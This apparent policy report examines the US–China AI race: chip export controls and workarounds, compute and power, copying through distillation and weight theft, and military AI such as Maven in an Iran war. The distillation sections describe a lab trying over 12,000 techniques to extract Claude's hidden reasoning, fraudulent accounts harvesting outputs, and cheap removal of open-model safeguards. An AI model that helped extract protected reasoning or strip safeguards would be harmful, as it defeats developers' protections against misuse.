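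In mid-November Alibaba launched Qwen4-Max, which it said rivalled the leading American models. DeepSeek said something similar about V4, so this claim deserves caution until outsiders test it. Alibaba did not publish the weights. If other Chinese companies also keep their best models closed, the gap between open and closed models will poorly measure the gap between the two countries.

These comparisons all leave out unreleased models. According to scaling01, Anthropic's staff had access to a version of Mythos Preview from 24 February, six weeks before the public heard of it. Chinese laboratories have unreleased models too. American companies may hold theirs back for longer because of concern about misuse, which would make the true lead longer than the published one, though nobody outside the companies can measure it.

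Most careful estimates for 2026 put publicly available Chinese models three to eight months behind American ones. The lag was shorter for a few weeks after Moonshot's best releases, and the longer estimates come from the hardest tests. The lag has clearly shrunk from 14 months in early 2024, but tests that developers can't prepare for provide little evidence that it has disappeared.

### Export controls and the ways around them

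The American lead in computing power is larger than the lead in models, and government policy has helped keep it that way. The American company Nvidia designs most of the best AI chips, and the Taiwanese company TSMC makes them. The most advanced chip factories depend on machines that only the Dutch company ASML builds, and the Dutch government has never let it sell them to China.

In October 2022 the Biden administration barred the sale to China of the most powerful AI chips and many of the tools for making them. Nvidia responded with slower chips that stayed just within the limits. The government tightened the limits a year later, and Nvidia designed an even weaker chip, the H20. The Trump administration blocked the H20 in April 2025 and allowed it again in July. On 8 December 2025, President Trump announced that Nvidia could sell the H200 to approved Chinese customers if the US government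 received 25 per cent of the revenue. The H200 had more than six times the H20's peak speed, though it was no longer Nvidia's best chip.

Chinese companies also obtained chips that they could not legally buy. The Center for a New American Security estimated in 2025 that smugglers had brought between 10,000 and several hundred thousand of them into China in 2024, with 140,000 as its middle estimate. Renting was simpler, because the controls applied to shipping chips to China and a Chinese developer could use the same chips over the internet in a data centre elsewhere, such as Malaysia.

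Megaspeed, a Singapore-based company, came under investigation for supplying American computing power to Chinese customers. The Commerce Department had delayed blacklisting it for months, according to *Recursive Self-Denial* (2026), a study by the American research firm Rhodium Group. Press reports said the department had paused its investigation after Nvidia's chief lawyer contacted its officials. The department blacklisted Megaspeed and six other organisations in Southeast Asia on 23 November 2026, after leaks about the affair caused a scandal.

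The government also closed the rental loophole that month, days before Trump met Xi Jinping in Shenzhen. The rule restricts Chinese AI developers' use of American chips in foreign data centres. It also requires licences for exports to five countries, mostly in Southeast Asia, from which chips are especially likely to reach China. Chinese chip designers will find it harder to use foreign factories under the rule. Rhodium Group calls it the biggest move on technology controls of Trump's second term. Rentals are harder to police than shipments, though, because no chip crosses a border and the customer may hide behind a foreign company.

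### How the compute gap could change by 2030

Rhodium Group modelled two policies. Under the transactional policy, the United States lets Chinese companies rent its chips, but only through the big American cloud providers. Under strict enforcement, it polices rentals and smuggling and withdraws the H200 licences. The table shows the projected ratio of computing power in the United States to the computing power Chinese companies could use anywhere, including rented chips.

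| Policy | 2027 | 2030, if China's chipmakers struggle | 2030, if they succeed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transactional | 7 | 5 | 3 |
| Strict enforcement | 12 | 17 | 5 |

Strict enforcement would raise the 2030 ratio from 5 to 17 if China's chipmakers struggle, but only from 3 to 5 if they succeed. Rhodium Group thinks a muddled course between the two policies is the most likely, because Washington fears Chinese retaliation and its officials are divided.

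Jensen Huang, who led Nvidia until he resigned in November, argued that controls push China to build its own chip industry sooner, while sales keep it dependent on American technology. If he is completely right, strict controls would cause China's chipmakers to succeed and lenient ones would cause them to struggle. In Rhodium Group's figures, the American advantage in 2030 would then be 5 to 1 under either policy, but in 2027 it would be 12 to 1 under strict controls and 7 to 1 under lenient ones. After 2030, strict controls would leave the United States facing a rival with a strong chip industry of its own.

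Huang's argument is stronger if the competition will be long than if the next two or three years will decide it. He also assumes that Beijing would slow its own chip programme if China could buy American chips freely. But according to Rhodium Group, the Chinese government is already trying to do without American chips, even when Washington offers them. Controls may still speed up that effort, because Chinese companies that can't buy from Nvidia have to buy from Chinese suppliers, which helps fund those suppliers' improvement.

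### Why a large lead in chips has produced a small lead in models

Kyle Dotterrer estimates that training efficiency triples each year. At that rate, a country with a seventh of the American computing power would need about 21 months to repeat the best American training run. The measured lag is well under half that.

Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, wrote on 4 December 2026 that better algorithms had contributed more than extra computing power to recent gains in capability. Anthropic trained most of its 2026 Claude models, including some that advanced the frontier, with fewer than 10²⁶ operations each. Outside estimates of the computing power used had usually been too high. Anthropic supports strict chip controls, so it had no obvious reason to play down the importance of computing power.

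China could carry out a training run of 10²⁶ operations. An H200 can perform about 10¹⁵ operations a second at best. If it averages 40 per cent of that, about 29,000 of them could finish the run in 100 days. That is roughly a fifth of the chips that smugglers may have brought into China in 2024 alone. Controls on chips can therefore make such a run more expensive but are unlikely to prevent it.

Chinese developers have managed with much less computing. Epoch AI estimates that training Moonshot's Kimi K2.5, released in January 2026, took about 5.8 × 10²⁴ operations, and that training GPT-5, released in August 2025, took 6.6 × 10²⁵. The two score similarly on Epoch AI's index, yet GPT-5 apparently took eleven times as much computing. If training methods become three times as efficient each year, that would explain less than a twofold saving over the six months between the releases. Some of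 the rest may come from training on American models' outputs and from preparing for public tests. Epoch AI also labels its GPT-5 figure speculative, and Kaplan's remarks are a reason to suspect that it is too high.

Kaplan still calls computing power "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research, because a laboratory has to try many ideas to find the few that work, and each trial needs chips. A country with fewer chips can easily copy a discovery, but it can't run as many experiments. The compute gap would matter more if AI systems took over most of the research, since each AI researcher would need chips to run on as well as for its experiments.

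### China's advantage in electricity

Chips need electricity, and China generated about 10,000 terawatt-hours of it in 2024, more than twice the American total of about 4,400. China also added around 430 gigawatts of generating capacity that year, against roughly 50 in the United States. A big AI data centre needs about one gigawatt. Much of the new Chinese capacity is wind and solar, which on average produce only a fraction of their maximum output, but the difference is still very large.

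China can make up for weaker chips by using more electricity, which is practical for a country with cheap and plentiful power. In 2025 the research firm SemiAnalysis compared Nvidia's 72-chip system with a Huawei system that links 384 Chinese chips. The Huawei system had about 1.7 times the computing power but drew about four times the electricity, or 2.3 times as much for the same amount of computing.

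China can make full use of its spare electricity only if its factories produce enough chips, and for now chips are the tighter limit. The extra power would help most in Rhodium Group's scenarios where Chinese chipmaking succeeds. In the United States, electricity could be the shortage instead, since new power lines and grid connections often take years. If American companies bought chips faster than they could plug them in, their usable lead would be smaller than their lead in chips owned.

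## Whether followers can copy what leaders build

Chinese companies have stayed within months of the American frontier with far less computing power, and copying may be one reason. How much copying helps depends on what the follower gets. A follower that learns a method from a published paper still has to train its own model. If it steals a model's weights (the trained parameters), it can skip that training, but the weights don't show how the model was made. In both cases it still needs chips to run AI on a large scale.

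### Papers, people and stolen weights

Published research is the easiest way to learn from a rival, and it explains much of what Kyle Dotterrer calls "idea fluidity". But a paper usually leaves out the training data and many engineering choices. The leading American companies have also become more secretive. When OpenAI released GPT-4 in March 2023, it withheld the model's size, training data and training compute, partly because of competition. Chinese laboratories now publish more about their best models than American ones do, so the leader also learns from its followers.

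Researchers know things that papers omit, such as how their team rescued a failing training run. Yao Shunyu, a researcher at OpenAI, moved to the Chinese company Tencent in 2025 and became its chief AI scientist. A recruit like that may save a laboratory months of trial and error. But recruits can't bring their old employer's data or chips, and their knowledge of its methods soon goes out of date.

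A government that steals a model's weights gets everything the model can do at the time. It can run the model without the developer watching, remove its safeguards and use it as a research assistant. But the government still has to work out for itself how to build a successor, and the stolen copy falls behind as the developer trains better models.

Weights are large, but not too large to steal. The 2.8 trillion parameters of Moonshot's Kimi K3, for example, would take up 2.8 terabytes at one byte each. A one-gigabit connection could carry that in about six hours:

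2.8 × 10¹² × 8 / 10⁹ = 22,400 seconds

If a company limited outgoing traffic to a hundredth of that speed, the theft would take 26 days, which would give its security staff much longer to notice.

Thieves may also want the technology used to train and run models. In January 2026 an American jury convicted Linwei Ding, a former Google engineer, of stealing confidential files about the company's AI chips and data centres while he secretly worked with Chinese companies.

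### Open-weight models

A foreign army can download an open-weight model instead of stealing one, then run it on a closed network and retrain it on military data. The developer can't take it back. In 2024 Reuters reported that researchers at the PLA's Academy of Military Sciences had built on Meta's Llama. Meta's terms prohibited military use, but the company had few ways to enforce them once the model was public, according to the Reuters story as republished by Daily Maverick (2024).

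The threat intelligence company Recorded Future (2025) judged that the PLA very likely used both foreign and Chinese models for intelligence work. It also described a December 2024 patent application in which a state-owned defence institute proposed training a military model on intercepted signals, reports from human sources and other intelligence. A rival could not download that data, even though it could download the same starting model.

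The PLA has less need of American open-weight models now that the best ones are Chinese. The Chinese models mainly help countries without leading laboratories of their own, including Russia. Beijing could cut off their access. A November 2026 report by the House Homeland Security Committee and the House Select Committee on the Chinese Communist Party says China has reportedly considered restricting foreign access to its most advanced models.

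### How distillation works

Distillation requires only access to a rival's model. A developer sends a stronger model many questions, saves the answers, and trains its own model to respond in the same way. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) acknowledges that companies routinely do this with their own models to make smaller, cheaper versions. The dispute is about doing it to a competitor's model without permission.

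The teacher's reasoning is especially valuable because an answer alone doesn't teach the student how to reach it. Anthropic therefore shows users only a summary of Claude's reasoning. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes how one Chinese laboratory tried more than 12,000 requests, each using a different technique, to extract the full reasoning. Most failed, but the laboratory used the successful ones in a larger campaign.

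In February 2026 Anthropic accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of collecting over 16 million exchanges through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. By September it had accused seven laboratories, and the volume was much larger. It published counts for five of the seven, but they cover different periods, so the daily averages are easier to compare than the totals.

| Laboratory | Exchanges with Claude (at least) | Period in 2026 | Average per day |
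|---|---|---|---|
| Alibaba | 151 million | May to July | 1.6 million |
| DeepSeek | 12.1 million | 14 days in July | 860,000 |
| Moonshot | 23 million | May to July | 250,000 |
| Zhipu (Z.ai) | 3.4 million | 17 days in June and July | 200,000 |
| Xiaomi | 400,000 | 20 days in March and April | 20,000 |

Alibaba did not immediately respond to Reuters' request for comment, according to Internazionale's *Anthropic disrupts Russian, Chinese AI campaigns targeting its Claude models* (2026).

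The student model learns from samples of the teacher model's behaviour, without receiving its weights or inheriting its safeguards. Anthropic's experiments suggest that better reasoning carries over to subjects the copied exchanges hardly mention, including biology and hacking. If so, a laboratory that copies ordinary programming help may also end up with a more dangerous model.

### Chinese military use of American models

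Chinese military researchers use distillation too. *Chinese military researchers tap US AI models to train defense systems* (Baptista, 2026) describes a Reuters review of more than 80 Chinese academic papers and patents. Sunny Cheung of the Jamestown Foundation, a Washington research group, had analysed over 60 papers, and Reuters found about two dozen more cases. Cheung said the researchers were capturing Western models' reasoning for surveillance, cyber warfare and tactical decisions.

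The full story on MyJoyOnline gives several examples. Researchers in PLA Unit 96941, which works on intelligence and cyber warfare, thought outside models unsuitable for classified material, so they had OpenAI's GPT-3.5 summarise software code and used the summaries to train a Chinese model that could run entirely inside military networks. At the North University of China, which has close links to the arms industry, researchers had Anthropic's Claude 3 Haiku write training examples for a program that monitors social media.

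Two other projects were closer to combat. One shrank an image-processing model so that a drone could analyse video and help choose targets after losing its radio link. The other put target recognition on tactical hardware for simulated naval operations with drones, ships and unmanned submarines. Reuters names no American model in either case, and the teacher models may have been Chinese.

GPT-3.5 came out in 2022 and was long out of date when the PLA unit's paper appeared in 2025. Claude 3 Haiku was a small, cheap model. The papers are good evidence that Chinese military researchers find American models useful, but weak evidence that the PLA has gained frontier abilities from them, though secret projects may use better models.

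Some defence researchers have used a current American model directly. Tom's Hardware's *Chinese military researchers and tech giants caught using Claude* summarises two cases from Anthropic's September report. One user drafted specifications for a system to shoot down torpedoes and a proposal of more than 200 pages. Anthropic thinks this user worked with a Chinese manufacturer hoping to supply the navy. Another user wrote roughly 16 software modules for suppressing air defences, with a default scenario that at one point contained 12 targets in Taiwan.

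Using Claude directly doesn't require training a model, but Anthropic can cut off access, and the user's secrets are exposed to Anthropic. Moonshot and DeepSeek secretly forwarded some of their own customers' requests to Claude and saved the answers for training. According to Anthropic, a user probably affiliated with the PLA therefore sent Claude surveillance data from hundreds of cameras in Chengdu, believing that Moonshot's Kimi was processing it.

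### How much of China's progress distillation explains

In September 2026 the National Security Agency (NSA), the FBI and CISA, the US government's cybersecurity agency, issued a joint warning about six Chinese companies: DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.ai. The warning, *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns* (2026), calls distillation the core of their strategy, "not merely a supplement", and says the Chinese government probably knew about it. According to the agencies, Moonshot used a significant amount of data from Claude Fable 5 to train Kimi K3. They also call DeepSeek's well-known training cost of $5.6 million misleading because it omits the true cost of the distilled data.

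Part of the case against DeepSeek doesn't fit the dates. The agencies list GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 among the models that DeepSeek distilled by mid-2025 to train V3 and R1. But those two models came out in August and September 2025, months after DeepSeek released V3 in December 2024 and R1 in January 2025. DeepSeek could have used them for later versions, but not for the original R1 that caused such a shock.

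The House committees also found that much of China's apparent progress "rests on capabilities extracted from American models". This confirmation is only partly independent, because the committees drew on the September advisory as well as classified briefings. The press release for their report, the Select Committee on the CCP's *China is Trying to Get U.S. Companies Addicted to Chinese AI Models* (2026), describes an inquiry focused mainly on American companies' use of Chinese models.

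China's government accuses Washington of AI "hegemonism" and says American firms do similar things. The charge of hypocrisy has some basis, since Anthropic paid $1.5 billion to settle a lawsuit by authors who accused it of downloading pirated books for training (Fortune, 2026). But the settlement doesn't show how much Chinese models gained from American ones. Chinese developers deny that their progress depends on foreign models, and Moonshot says Kimi K3 came from its own innovations, according to the Reuters story in MyJoyOnline.

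The amount of copied text is small compared with everything a model learns from. DeepSeek trained V3 on about 14.8 trillion tokens, the fragments of words that language models process. If Alibaba's 151 million exchanges averaged 2,000 tokens each, they would total 302 billion tokens, or about 2 per cent of V3's training data. But developers use such material late in training, when a few good examples can change a model's behaviour considerably. A Chinese laboratory still needs its own chips and engineers to build a capable model first. Distillation therefore probably explains more of the Chinese models' skill at programming and agent work than of their underlying knowledge.

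Much of the public evidence comes from Anthropic, which competes with these companies and supports strict chip controls. Its records can show how many answers a lab collected, but not how much worse that lab's models would have been without them.

### Whether a copier can draw level

A simple model helps to separate copying from original research. Suppose the leader's best model improves by *g* points each generation. The follower copies the leader's previous model well enough to close a share *q* of the gap, and its own research adds *r* points. If the gap is *D* just after one of the leader's releases, then after the next release it is

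(1 − *q*)*D* + *g* − *r*

and over many generations it settles at

(*g* − *r*) / *q*

With *g* = 10, *q* = 0.8 and no research of its own, the follower stays 12.5 points behind. If its research adds 5 points a generation, the gap falls to 6.25. It catches up only if its research adds 10 points, as much as the leader's progress. Even a perfect copier with no research of its own stays one generation behind, because it can copy a model only after the leader has built it.

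People who think followers will stay behind can also point to the limits of distillation. Trevor Koverko, co-founder of the AI data company Sapien, told Reuters that distilled models remain less capable than the models they are distilled from. He said distillation can move selected abilities into a cheaper system that the user controls, but does not make anyone independent of frontier AI.

Followers might catch up because copying leaves them more money and computing power for original work, which raises *r*. A follower can also copy the best skills of several American models, then train further on tasks where a computer can check the answers. This training can make its model better than the ones it copied. Voters preferred Kimi K3's web pages to those of Claude Fable 5, which would be surprising if K3 were only an imperfect copy.

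Followers can also use the leader's AI to speed up their own research. According to Anthropic, Alibaba used Claude to help develop training environments and study new model designs, and SenseTime used it to launch and monitor training runs. If AI is making American laboratories faster, Chinese rivals with access to it get some of the same benefit. The argument for a runaway lead is therefore stronger if the leader keeps its best research models to itself.

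### How long secrecy can protect a lead

American companies already withhold some of their most capable models. Anthropic hasn't released Mythos Preview or Mythos 5 to the general public, and it reported in September that it had seen no attempts to distil either model. OpenAI said its Astra model had reached a "critical" level of hacking ability and, according to Axios' *OpenAI gets cautious as Anthropic courts customers ahead of IPOs* (2026), planned to limit its strongest cyber capabilities to trusted testers at first.

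American intelligence agencies can use models that their rivals cannot buy. *U.S. military wants AI dominance. Feuds and China may thwart it* (2026) reports that the NSA used the model Mythos to find and repair weaknesses in the Pentagon's systems. Officials were also testing whether it could break into highly protected foreign networks. A recently departed official said that giving up Mythos would have been "unilateral disarmament". Secrecy can also hurt the country that imposes it, as when the Trump administration briefly cut off foreigners' access to Mythos and locked out some of the model's inventors.

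Withholding Mythos Preview seems to have delayed rivals by about five months in one dangerous skill. The House committees report that in September an American developer found Zhipu's newest open-weight model comparable to Mythos Preview at building complete cyber attacks without help. The committees concluded that no one could still assume Chinese models were safely six months behind in cybersecurity. A five-month gap is consistent with the usual estimates, but anyone could now download an ability that in April was considered too dangerous for general release. Removing the model's safeguards would cost a few thousand dollars in computing.

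Zhipu apparently reached that level without copying Mythos. Anthropic says Zhipu also tried to copy hacking skills from Claude Fable, gave up when Fable's safeguards spoiled the results, and turned to another American company's leading model.

Five months of exclusive use could still matter a lot, because a spy agency that breaks into a network may keep its access long after rivals have similar tools.

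The most striking secret so far concerns cryptography, which protects messages, payments and military communications. On 2 December 2026 the NSA urged operators of sensitive American networks to speed up their move to post-quantum cryptography, newer methods designed to withstand quantum computers. Tsai's *NSA Post-Quantum Cryptography Advisory* (2026) quotes the agency's explanation that AI companies had disclosed discoveries affecting some systems in current use. Paoletto's *Tech Giants Unite Behind US Warning Over Quantum Encryption Threat* (2026) reports that the NSA and two other government bodies saw no "immediate and widespread threat".

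Three days later Anthropic and OpenAI (2026) announced that they had separately found mathematical weaknesses while testing unreleased models. They said the weaknesses had always existed and did not affect the US government's post-quantum standards. Both companies have restricted access to the findings and are withholding their methods and exactly when they found the weaknesses. In July, by contrast, Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) had openly described two attacks that did not affect any systems in use.

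The separate discoveries suggest that this kind of secret will not last long. If only one laboratory had found such weaknesses, it might have been lucky or had a rare insight. Two successes make it more likely that any laboratory with good enough models can find them if it looks. The companies warned that "American labs are not the only research labs". By making the announcement, they also told rivals there was something to find.

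Evidence from two American companies is not fully independent, though, because they hire from the same pool of researchers and build similar models. It is also unclear from their statement whether they found the same weaknesses. Chinese laboratories are further behind unreleased American models than released ones. Even so, the gap between models is a matter of months, so the secret is unlikely to last the decade that a lasting lead requires.

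Anthropic and OpenAI plan to move their own systems to the new standards by the first half of 2027. A rival that discovers the weaknesses later will gain little from networks that have already switched, but switching can't protect messages intercepted beforehand. The NSA warned that adversaries are collecting encrypted information now to read once they can.

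## How far the United States has turned AI into military power

The American lead in AI models is short enough that slow purchasing or a dispute with a supplier can use it up before the armed forces benefit. Most of the evidence on how well the Pentagon is adopting AI comes from 2026, when it set itself a deadline for installing new models and then fought a war against Iran, using AI to help choose targets.

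### The 30-day target

Defence Secretary Pete Hegseth's January strategy centres on seven "Pace-Setting Projects". According to the Department of War's *Release of the War Department’s AI Acceleration Strategy*, they include drone swarms, AI agents that help manage battles, and faster ways of turning intelligence into weapons.

Hegseth also tried to make delay harder. Holland & Knight's *Department of War's Artificial Intelligence-First Agenda* (2026), a law firm's guide for defence contractors, says the department's AI office must measure how fast each project deploys its tools. The office reports the results monthly to Emil Michael, the under secretary for research and engineering. Anyone who refuses a valid request for data has seven days to justify the refusal to Michael.

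The strategy calls its 30-day target "AI model parity", meaning that soldiers should have the same models as the public, not that countries should be equally matched. If the department met the target, the leader's fielding delay in the earlier formula would fall to a month, and American forces would keep most of the country's lead in models.

The department has met the one-month target at least once. An unnamed official quoted in *U.S. military wants AI dominance. Feuds and China may thwart it* said that it had integrated a version of Google's Gemini within four days of the commercial release. But the department's chatbot service, GenAI.mil, had already been offering Gemini since it opened on 9 December 2025, according to Arroyo (2025), in *Hegseth Memo Instructs Defense Dept. to Use Military AI Platform*. Grok and ChatGPT joined only on 31 August 2026, 265 days after the launch, according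 to Vincent (2026), in *Grok and ChatGPT join Gemini in Pentagon’s enterprise genAI portal*. The department had been planning to add Grok since around the time of the strategy. A month therefore looks realistic for a new version from an approved supplier, but adding a new supplier can take most of a year.

A model is also less useful when the rest of the computer system limits what people can do with it. *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October* (Vincent, 2026) reports one official's account that 20 minutes with Claude at home produced as much work as four hours on government systems. The official could not connect GenAI.mil to other software, use it in an email inbox or build agents with it. This is one person's estimate, and access evidently varied, because GenAI.mil staff were teaching sailors in Hawaii to build agents that July. Still, a twelvefold difference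 would affect that official's output far more than a model a few months newer would.

Outsiders have little to go on beyond such examples. The AI office was renamed this autumn after President Trump told agencies to call AI "super intelligence". In November, *Questions about DOD’s frontier AI organization linger after Trump-ordered rebrand* (Vincent, 2026) reported that experts were urging the office to publish as much about its work as it used to.

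### Drones ordered and drones delivered

The Pentagon has had much more trouble buying drones than chatbots. The table compares its main programmes. LUCAS is a cheap one-way attack drone, and Collaborative Combat Aircraft are jet-powered drones meant to fly alongside crewed fighters.

| Programme | Target | Progress |
|---|---|---|
| Replicator, launched in 2023 | Several thousand cheap drones by August 2025 | Hundreds by the deadline |
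| Drone Dominance, announced in its present form in December 2025 | 30,000 small attack drones at about $5,000 each in the first phase, rising to 150,000 at about $2,300 in the last | A Ukrainian company came first in the opening competition, in early 2026 |
| Collaborative Combat Aircraft | 100 to 150 in the first batch, with the first in service by the end of the decade | Two competing prototypes first flew in August and October 2025 |
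| LUCAS | A $30 million contract in summer 2025 | In combat against Iran less than a year later |

Most of the drones that Replicator delivered were Switchblades, which cost roughly $100,000 each and had struggled against Russian jamming in Ukraine. Two officials who worked on the programme told Steckler that bureaucracy was a key reason for the poor result. Replicator had no budget of its own, so it depended on money from the army, navy and air force, which insisted on their existing contracts. A committee from the services chose the aircraft. One office then managed the Switchblade's airframe and another its warhead.

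Drone Dominance is more ambitious, but even its targets are small by the standards of the war in Ukraine. Ukrainian forces use about 9,000 drones a day, so 30,000 would last them a little over three days. The Ukrainian company SkyFall, working with the British-based firm Skycutter, won the first competition with 99.3 points out of 100, more than ten ahead of the runner-up. Other companies are developing AI to overcome jamming, but a pilot steers SkyFall's drone through a fibre-optic cable that the enemy can't jam.

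The LUCAS drone shows that the Pentagon can move quickly. Its manufacturer, SpektreWorks, may have as few as fifteen employees. The company copied the design from Iran's Shahed drone, which saved it much of the work. Nobody yet knows how many LUCAS drones it could build in a long war.

### How Maven works

The United States has made much more progress with software that finds targets. Since 2017, Project Maven has grown from a tool for sorting drone video into the Maven Smart System, a platform run by the data-analysis company Palantir.

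Feldstein (2026) reports in *The Unintended Consequences of Iran's Asymmetric Strategy and America's AI War* that before officers had Maven, they listed targets in Excel, made the pictures in PowerPoint and sent their written analysis to commanders as Word documents. Maven brings the intelligence together on one screen. In the Iran war it ranked possible targets, produced coordinates for them, recommended a weapon for each and drafted a legal justification. A commander then approved or rejected the strike, and the whole process took "four clicks".

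The journalist Katrina Manson, whose book on Maven is quoted by Feldstein, writes that the project raised the number of targets American forces could hit in a day from fewer than 100 to 1,000. Steckler attributes that increase to computer vision, the older kind of AI that recognises objects in images. Large language models then raised the number to 5,000. The model in use, Anthropic's Claude, streamlined the operators' work after something else had found a target such as a missile launcher, so it did not need to be better at spotting one.

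Maven also needs far fewer people. In the 2003 invasion of Iraq, about 2,000 staff worked around the clock to generate some 20,000 strikes. By 2020, twenty soldiers with Maven could handle the same volume of work. The Pentagon's goal in 2024 was 1,000 targeting decisions an hour, which Feldstein equates with one every 72 seconds. The two figures agree if twenty people share the work:

20 × (3,600 / 72) = 1,000 decisions an hour

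### The strikes on Iran

American forces hit more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours of the war and more than 13,000 in the first 38 days. AI helped planners combine intelligence, set priorities and put together strike packages, according to Foreign Policy's *How the Pentagon Can Manage the Risks of AI Warfare* (2026).

The 5,000 a day is a capacity, and the actual rate was much lower:

13,000 / 38 ≈ 342 targets a day

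That is 7 per cent of the stated capacity. Even the opening day, much of which planners can prepare in advance, used only about a fifth. Processing targets was no longer the main limit on the campaign. By the ceasefire, planners had largely run out of high-value targets. The forces were also running short of weapons. They had fired over 1,000 Tomahawk cruise missiles and used about half of their extended-range stealth cruise missiles. The increase from 100 to 1,000 probably made a large difference to the war, but it is hard to see what the further increase to 5,000 added, except that fewer people could do the work.

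Meanwhile, Iran kept firing, launching over 2,000 drones and 500 ballistic missiles in the first week. By the ceasefire it had fired more than 1,300 missiles and carried out more than 4,400 drone attacks. These attacks damaged or destroyed at least 228 structures or pieces of equipment at military sites across the region. The losses included a $540 million E-3 radar aircraft on a Saudi airfield and a $300 million radar in Jordan that the THAAD missile defence system depends on. Iran also struck more than eighty energy facilities and closed the Strait of Hormuz.

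Defending against these attacks was expensive. Countries in the region used over 800 Patriot missiles in the first days. At $3.7 million each, the price of the latest type, that comes to about $3 billion. Crews normally fire two at each incoming weapon, while a Shahed drone costs at most $50,000.

Iran also suffered heavy losses, including most of its senior leaders and much of its navy, and damage worth about 57 per cent of its annual output. But intelligence reports later suggested that it had regained the use of most of its missile sites, including 30 of the 33 along the strait. Steckler concludes that AI greatly increased the speed and scale of the strikes without bringing strategic success. He compares counting targets to counting sorties and bomb tonnage in the Vietnam War, which was a famously poor guide to who was winning.

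The Americans could use Maven to locate launchers, but it couldn't replace the missiles fired at them, prevent Iran from repairing the sites, or make Iran's remaining leaders give in. Paul Scharre drew a similar lesson from the same war, arguing that cheap drones have ended the American technological advantage.

The war is a weaker guide to a conflict between great powers. In a fight over Taiwan, an invasion fleet would have to cross open water within days, and hitting a few hundred ships quickly could decide the outcome, which hitting 13,000 targets in Iran did not. The shortage of weapons would be worse, though, because a force that finds targets five times as fast can also use up its weapons five times as fast.

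Speed also puts civilians at risk. Feldstein argues that an officer with about 70 seconds to judge a target will tend to approve it, even when the evidence is thin. One American strike hit a school in the town of Minab and killed more than 150 children. The *New York Times* verified damage to at least 22 schools and 17 healthcare facilities. We can't tell from these figures how many of the mistakes came from Maven, since people working with paper maps have bombed schools too, but the figures give commanders a practical reason to slow the software down.

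### Steckler's eight barriers

In August 2026, the Carnegie Endowment, a Washington think tank, published Steckler's study of what would slow the armed forces' adoption of AI. He chose autonomous drones as his case because they involve nearly every difficulty at once. He drew on his years as an Army aviation officer and on interviews with Pentagon officials, Ukrainian soldiers, drone makers and academics. He sorted the obstacles into eight groups and considered how an all-out war against a rival such as China would affect each.

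| Barrier | Example | In an all-out war |
|---|---|---|
| Technical problems | The best object-detection models that fit on small devices do about 30 per cent worse than laboratory versions | Money and talent would help, but the hardest problems might remain |
| Military culture | Army pilots treated drones as assistants to helicopters | Would persist at first, then give way |
| Bureaucracy | Replicator had to use the services' existing contracts | Would speed up considerably |
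| Politics | Congress blocked the Air Force's attempts to retire an ageing drone for over a decade | Among the first to fall |
| Industry | One manufacturer put the cost of components at 100 times more without Chinese parts | The hardest shortages would remain |
| Testing | An uncrewed naval helicopter flew in 2013 but was not cleared for operations until 2019 | Faster, but with some minimum standard of safety |
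| Integration into units | A warship captain fighting the Houthis put off an AI software update because he was unsure of it | Would remain complicated, however urgent the need |
| Human oversight | Pilots in Afghanistan in the late 2010s sometimes waited an hour for permission to fire | Some steps would speed up, but commanders would still have to approve attacks |

Steckler's most detailed example is one he took part in. In Iraq in 2006, an Army task force paired drones with Apache attack helicopters, and its commander said the share of successful missions rose from 80 per cent to as much as 95. From 2014 the Army tried to repeat this with the Shadow, an ageing surveillance drone that could not take off as quickly as an Apache or fly in the same weather. Some units left their Shadows at home when they went to war. But officers earned promotion by reporting success, so the Army continued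 the project until 2025. In 2021 it named Steckler's squadron its top aviation battalion, partly for the squadron's commitment to pairing the two aircraft.

The Army fitted a new technology around the machine it already valued, as the British admirals had done with their carriers. After that, nobody had a good way to tell the generals that the combination didn't work.

The wartime column matters most for a contest between great powers. Laws and habits can change in weeks, but a country can't quickly build factories for the motors and batteries it has always bought from China, or train tens of thousands of drone pilots. Ukraine trained over 50,000 in 2025, while the US Army's new course on attack drones lasts three weeks and runs six times a year. The United States had two years to prepare before it entered the Second World War. Steckler doubts it would have as long before another major war,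 so he thinks what it builds and practises in peacetime will matter more than what it improvises once war begins.

He gives examples of each barrier but does not measure how many months each one adds, so his study doesn't show which to remove first. He also acknowledges that drones are among the hardest cases. Software needs neither motors nor airspace, so a similar study of chatbots or targeting software would probably have found faster adoption.

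He also warns against removing every barrier. In May 2025 the Pentagon cut the staff of its weapons-testing office by nearly 74 per cent and its budget by 80 per cent. These cuts save time only if the weapons work. Soldiers who have seen a system fail may refuse to use it, and the time saved in testing is then lost on the battlefield.

### Evidence of faster adoption

Maven's spread is the best evidence that the American military can adopt AI quickly. Harper (2026), in *More than 100K personnel use Maven Smart System*, cites a Pentagon official who said it had more than 100,000 users by September 2026. Terrill (2026), in *US Marine Corps makes Maven available service-wide*, reports that the Marine Corps opened it to all its commands in October 2026. Armed forces often add new tools without giving up the old ones, but the Pentagon's AI chief says in Croxton (2026), *Maven is becoming the Pentagon’s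 everything app*, that Maven has replaced "six, eight, ten" systems for analysing data.

The war sped up the military's use of AI. During the fighting, Transportation Command, which moves American troops and supplies around the world, placed technical experts beside its staff. Vincent (2026) reports in *Tech expert ‘embeds’ prototyped dozens of apps alongside Transcom operators* that they built prototypes of dozens of apps. If AI lets a few programmers write a tool in days for officers working beside them, it removes some of the usual delay of writing requirements and waiting for a contractor.

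These cases, together with LUCAS, fit Steckler's account fairly well, although the number of users reveals little about how they use the software, and a prototype may never become a dependable tool. The Pentagon has moved fastest with software that speeds up a job its staff already do, and with one simple drone copied from an enemy. It has moved slowly where AI would require new factories or a different way of fighting. The United States may therefore have a real lead in processing intelligence and targets but little or no lead in drones.

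### The dispute with Anthropic

The Pentagon also has to agree on terms with the companies that make the models. Anthropic signed a $200 million contract with the department in July 2025 (Press Rundown, *U.S. appeals court upholds Pentagon’s supply chain risk designation of Anthropic*, 2026). The company wanted assurances that nobody would use Claude for fully autonomous weapons or mass surveillance of Americans, while the department wanted to use it for "all lawful purposes".

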